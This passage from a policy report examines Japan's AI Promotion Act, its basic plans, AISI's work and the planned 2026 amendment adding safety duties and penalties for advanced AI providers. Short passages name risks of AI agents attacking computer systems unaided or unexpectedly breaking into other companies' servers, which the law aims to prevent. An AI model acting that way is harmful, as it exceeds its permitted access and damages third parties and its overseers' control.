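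That flexibility suits Japan, which could argue that guidelines and existing laws are appropriate measures. The rules for public authorities would be harder to meet with guidelines alone. However, a country that signs the treaty is not bound by it until it ratifies, and Japan did not ratify it while Ishiba was in office. The treaty also needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to enter into force.

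The United States and Britain both signed the convention in 2024 but later declined to sign the much weaker Paris statement. The US government had changed in between, so signatures alone are limited evidence of a country's position.

Japan has since shown interest in hosting one of these summits. In 2026, a Japanese vice-minister discussed the idea and the risks of frontier AI with officials from countries including Britain, Canada and Australia, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

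### AI in Ishiba's own diplomacy

Ishiba mostly discussed AI with other leaders as an industrial matter. He met President Trump in Washington on 7 February 2025, the day the OECD launched the company reports. In their joint statement, they said they would work together to lead the world in critical technologies, including AI, quantum computing and advanced chips, but did not mention the Hiroshima process.

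At the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that dealt mainly with helping governments and small companies adopt AI and with the energy it needs. Canada's presidency later produced a toolkit for small firms that built on the results of the Hiroshima AI Process. Two years after the Hiroshima summit, the G7's leaders were giving more attention to AI adoption than to the behaviour of AI developers, as Ishiba was in Japan.

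Ishiba made his most concrete promise on 20 August at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development in Yokohama, where he said that Japan would train 30,000 people in AI in Africa over three years. Three days later he and South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung agreed to cooperate more on AI and hydrogen, and at the end of the month he and India's Prime Minister Narendra Modi started a joint AI initiative. All of these were offers of training, investment or research, which Japan could deliver without any agreement on rules.

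### The AI Safety Institute

AISI did the technical part of this cooperation. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state body, and is not a separate legal entity. Its head, Akiko Murakami, was also deputy chair of the group that prepared the Act. The experts described AISI as a hub for knowledge about AI safety that should write guidance and build ties with its counterparts abroad. It could not require companies to submit models for testing, and it had a far smaller staff than its British counterpart.

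AISI published its two main guides in September 2024, just before Ishiba took office, and updated both in March 2025. One sets out what to look for when evaluating an AI system, under ten headings that include toxic output, misinformation, privacy, security and robustness. The other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both guides are advisory and are most useful to companies that build products on someone else's model.

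The institute also joined test exercises with its counterparts in other countries. In one led by Singapore, participants tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, to see whether safeguards built mainly around English still worked. They reported in June 2025 that the safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages, and that people still needed to check the AI systems that graded the answers. Such testing is a good use of a small institute, since an American developer has less reason than AISI to look for failures in Japanese.

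### AI in military equipment

The experts behind the Act left military uses of AI to the security ministries. On 6 June 2025, two days after the government promulgated the Act, the Ministry of Defence published its own guidelines for research and development of equipment that uses AI.

The ministry first classifies a planned system as high or low risk, according to how far the AI influences its destructive power. A high-risk system goes through a legal and policy review before development starts. Reviewers check that it can comply with international humanitarian law, and they must stop the project if the system would be a fully autonomous lethal weapon, one that can kill without human involvement. In a technical review, reviewers then check, among other things, whether operators can understand and control the system, whether its designers have reduced bias and malfunctions, and who is responsible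 for its use. The team in charge of a low-risk system does its own check against the requirements.

These rules are firmer than anything the Act requires of civilian companies, because the ministry can refuse to develop a system that does not meet them. But the ministry set them itself, so a later minister could loosen them without a vote in the Diet. They also leave room for judgement about how much human involvement is enough, particularly when a person has only seconds to approve a target the AI has picked.

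### How far Japan leads

Ishiba wanted Japanese rules that other countries could take as a model, and his experts wanted Japan to lead the international discussion. Japan arguably does lead it, having started the process behind what the OECD describes as the only international system in which companies report on their efforts towards trustworthy AI. Four of the leading American developers have used the system twice, although their government rejected the Paris statement. Companies would have had to do more under a binding treaty, but states can keep much of their freedom even when they sign one, as the Council of Europe's convention shows.

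Outsiders mostly cannot check what companies report. The usual objection is that all this is voluntary, but even a voluntary report can embarrass a company if outsiders can check it.

According to Cabinet Office minutes, a member of Ishiba's expert panel said in December 2024 that Japan had led the effort to adopt the OECD AI principles, but surveys showed that few people in Japan knew of them. The member added that Japanese companies did not always appear to follow them. One principle says that people harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation and challenge it. The member doubted that Japanese employers who use AI in hiring allow this, and wanted Japan to comply with the principles quickly.

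Japan leads in drafting and in bringing countries together, but there is little evidence that this has changed what companies do. The government could gather better evidence without a new treaty. Eleven of the 44 organisations on the OECD's list are Japanese, and Article 16 of the Act already allows the government to study how companies use AI and advise them. Officials could compare those eleven companies' reports with their actual practice and publish the findings.

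## How the Act has worked, its critics and the 2026 revision

The Act's first results were a national plan and a set of guidelines. Work on the plan began under Ishiba, and his successor, Sanae Takaichi, finished it. On 19 December 2025 the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the draft AI Basic Plan and the Article 13 guidelines at a ten-minute meeting, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. The cabinet adopted the plan four days later.

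Takaichi kept Ishiba's direction and promised more money and staff. His four principles became the plan's four pillars, and she too called for a counter-offensive. At the December meeting she told ministers to open the government's own generative AI system, Gennai, to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026, and to expand AISI to about 200 people, the size of its British counterpart. She promised to invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI measures for the time being, and asked for a fuller plan by the summer, with investment targets and institutional reforms.

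### The second plan and the guidelines

The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) attributes the revision to the rapid spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, act, check the result and try again. In December the government had mainly wanted people to try AI, but by July it wanted "AI Transformation" (AX), in which organisations rethink how they make decisions and work on the assumption that AI is available.

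The government chose to focus on industry-specific AI and physical AI, because both can draw on data from Japanese workplaces. It also wanted to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company for AI. By July, 180,000 government employees were using AI in their work. However, the government acknowledged that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment.

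The second plan also describes risks that had grown in the previous six months, including disputes over people's likenesses, voice recordings and copyright, and worries about emotional dependence on AI. It was less clear who was responsible when an agent made a mistake, and an agent might find and attack a weakness in a computer system without help. The government responded with "responsible agile governance", which combines frequently revised rules with technical controls and better management inside organisations. The law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) noted that the plan also commits the government to an active and continuous review of the law, including the Act itself.

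Companies have two sets of non-binding guidelines to read, the new Article 13 guidelines and the two ministries' older AI Guidelines for Business, which cover everyday practice. The ministries issued version 1.1 of the business guidelines in 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group warned companies not to assume that they need do nothing, because the two documents fill in what the Act leaves out. The advice is sensible for a company that cares about its standing with Japanese ministries and customers.

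The risk section of the business guidelines is already under revision. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reported that an expert group had met three times since August to draw up a new classification of risks, and that officials had not published their briefing papers for any of the meetings. Keeping these papers secret does not suit guidance that works only if companies and the public trust it.

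### Why voluntary guidance can work in Japan

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed the Act's record in the journal *Risk Sciences*. *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a summary from the journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, explains why they think recommendations can constrain Japanese companies. Ministries have long steered business through administrative guidance, which is formally optional. Companies take compliance and reputation seriously, and organised business works closely with the ministries. A company that ignores a guideline therefore risks its reputation and its relations with officials, even if it cannot be fined.

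Wang and Yokoyama found that personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed, and that trial use in companies approached international levels. This fits the government's aims but is weak evidence that the Act caused the rise, because chatbots improved and spread worldwide in the same period. The findings also seem to conflict with the government's statement that the gap with other countries had widened, though both can be true if they describe different periods or kinds of use.

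The gap between large and small companies in actual AI deployment did not narrow. Wang argues that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI, but that small companies lack the capital, technical staff and managers with the authority to make changes that they would need to replace old systems and redesign work. This is a serious problem for Ishiba's regional policy, since the businesses he most wanted to help are often small. The second plan's emphasis on reorganising work suggests that the government had noticed the same difficulty, although asking small companies to reorganise does not give them the technical staff they need to do it.

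The team's surveys also found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest on factual tests of AI knowledge but were the least confident in their own understanding. This complicates the usual view that the Japanese public knows little about AI. Respondents' reluctance about AI came mostly from a lack of trust.

Wang and Yokoyama were less satisfied with the Act as protection against rare and severe events. Voluntary compliance may work well for years and then fail when such an event occurs. They also feared that writing promotion into law would make it harder to add regulation later, though the government can adjust policy through the plan's yearly revision without amending the Act. KeAi Publishing released its summary on 19 October 2026. Nine days later a government working group began discussing binding rules, so the Act had not hindered new regulation as much as they feared.

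### Copyright, personal data and disinformation

Before the Act passed, newspaper publishers and the recording industry asked for disclosure of training data but did not get it. Japanese copyright law generally allows developers to copy works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The Intellectual Property Strategic Program that Ishiba's government adopted in June 2025 left that exception in place.

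Under Takaichi, officials drafted a voluntary code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI. Companies would "comply or explain", either following each principle or stating why they do not. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, objected that the draft claimed to follow the spirit of the Act without identifying an article as its basis. It also found the standard for an acceptable explanation unclear, and wanted companies to be able to use their existing reports instead of a new format. The objection about the unclear standard is fair, and would trouble rights holders too, because a developer could decline to disclose its training data and still say it has complied with the code.

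Japan's privacy law, which has its own regulator, covers personal data used to train AI. The Diet amended that law on 10 July 2026. That January, the regulator had proposed relaxing consent rules for compiling statistics, including some AI development, and introducing financial penalties for serious breaches. Some members of the working group on the Act wanted to keep privacy separate because they thought AI law should not cover every risk that involves AI. That division makes sense as long as the privacy regulator has the means to deal with AI developers.

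Disinformation became an issue in the upper house election of July 2025, less than two months after the Act passed. Taira, the digital minister, told reporters during the campaign that there had been reports of foreign interference. The Act gave the government no power to remove false posts or punish the people who made them. In December Yoshimasa Hayashi, the minister for internal affairs, responded to such concerns by pointing to research, telling the Headquarters that the first plan included technology to counter AI-generated false information, according to the Cabinet Office. Detection tools may help, but they do little about false stories that people want to believe. There is also good reason to be cautious about removal powers, because a government that can order political posts removed during an election could abuse them.

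### Article 16 in practice

The most common criticism is that the government cannot make companies obey. According to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), the Yomiuri newspaper reported that critics considered the Act ineffective because it has no penalties. Both Diet committees had raised a similar concern before the Act passed.

The government has since provided evidence for it. In an outline of 18 November 2026, the working group wrote that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated, 日本時事新聞 reported. The working group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so it is impossible to tell whether the companies were foreign developers beyond the reach of administrative guidance or Japanese ones less obedient than the Act's drafters had assumed.

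Two public disputes give some idea of what official pressure can do, though it is unclear how much the government relied on Article 16 in either. In October 2025, shortly before Ishiba left office, his government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from infringing the copyright of anime and manga. OpenAI had already said it would give rights holders more control. In January 2026 Takaichi's government asked X to prevent its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people without their consent. X announced restrictions the same week, but several other governments were also pressing it. Japan may have contributed to both changes, but neither case shows that it could have obtained them alone.

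The working group discussed Article 16 at its first meeting, on 28 October. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarised the minutes, which do not identify speakers. One view was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and failed in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so members asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. They also noted that laws on particular industries mostly cover the use of AI and leave model development and experiments unregulated.

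### The planned amendment

The working group has seven members, including academics, lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The group's legal basis for reopening the Act is the review clause that the Diet passed in 2025.

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into specified and other risks. In their view, only one of the four combinations, specified risks from highly capable AI, strongly needed new binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the rest. Officials also proposed to regulate providers before users, because criminal law and industry laws already deal with much of what users do.

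The outline of 18 November gives the specified risks as misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. According to 日本時事新聞, the amendment would contain:

- a duty on providers to take safety measures against these risks
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer when the government asks for a report
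- government power to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duties or disobeying an order
- a larger role for AISI

The working group called the penalties "indirect" because a provider would commit no offence merely by having poor safeguards. Officials would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored them, and only then seek a penalty. This protects companies from punishment under untested standards. But the process could be too slow for sudden events, because an attacker could use a poorly protected model before officials had finished their recommendation. Members had raised emergency orders and direct penalties for cases involving public safety, but the group settled on indirect penalties.

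Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. Companies that build another provider's AI into their own products would probably have lighter duties, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. The outline does not give a capability threshold. The EU and California both base theirs on the amount of computation used in training, but members expected the computation needed for a given ability to fall and wanted tests of what a model can do. Such tests would be a better guide to danger, though a company needs to know whether the law applies before it launches a service.

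The panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a Jiji news agency report, describes duties to prevent cyberattacks and report serious incidents, backed by orders and penalties. Sina (2026), relaying a Kyodo news agency report, adds that models would have to refuse questions about attack methods or making biological weapons, and that providers would have to stop their AI from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. Users would face no penalties.

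Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and public naming of companies that do not comply. He also reports a plan to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. The Jiji and Kyodo reports don't specify the size of the fines or the length of the prison terms, so Faisal's figures are best treated as provisional. If they are right, the fine would be small for a leading AI developer. The EU, by comparison, can fine providers of general-purpose models 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Inspections and public naming might matter more to a large company than the fine.

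The change is narrower than headlines about penalties suggest. The working group wrote that it would be inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and that Japan's basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change. The government is loosening other rules at the same time. In October a new reform council began considering how AI could do work that the law reserves for lawyers and tax accountants, iNews24 reported. On 5 December, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and rules to allow wider use of AI. Ishiba had asked for this kind of reform in September 2025.

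### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers. 日本時事新聞 described the papers of three other companies.

Anthropic said that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It suggested binding duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and report. It proposed counting reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards a legal reporting duty. This would save companies work, but the OECD does not verify those reports, so the Japanese government would have to check them itself.

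Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, and aligned with existing cybersecurity reporting. But it thought safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or nationality, including those that let anyone download their models. Google is right that duplicate reports waste time, but if companies report only actual damage, officials will not hear about near misses that could warn them of future accidents.

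SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese models, wanted trade secrets protected and reports limited to what officials need. Its main concern was that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear costs their foreign competitors did not. The working group accepted much of this, including equal coverage of foreign services, but has not explained how Japan would enforce an order against a provider with no office or assets in the country.

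### A sexual deepfake under existing law and the amendment

If a man in Japan uses a foreign image generator to turn a colleague's photograph into a sexual picture and posts it online, he can be prosecuted for defamation, and for publicly displaying obscene material if the picture is explicit enough. The police first have to identify him, which may require information from a foreign platform. These offences generally do not apply if he keeps the picture to himself, and they do not punish the company that runs the generator.

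Article 16 fits the case reasonably well because the picture has infringed the woman's rights. Officials could study how common such pictures are, ask the company what safeguards it uses, and advise it to block them. They could ask again if the company did not reply, but they could not order it to change the generator. Article 16 also gives the woman no claim for compensation.

The amendment as outlined would probably not help her. It covers providers whose AI could play a central part in causing grave harm, and officials may exempt specialised services that pose little risk by design. Even if the generator belonged to a company with a powerful chatbot, that company's new duties would concern cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour. Producing the picture a user asked for is not unexpected behaviour, and harm to one person is unlikely to count as serious disruption of society. The amendment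 would not penalise the man either, because it does not apply to users.

The government is also working on part of the problem elsewhere. In December 2025 Hitoshi Kikawada, the minister for children's policy, told the Headquarters that a group on protecting young people online had listed sexual deepfakes of children among its subjects and was following a timetable from September, according to the Cabinet Office. The woman in Osaka is an adult, so she would still depend on the police, on the platform's willingness to take the picture down, or on a civil suit she would have to bring herself.
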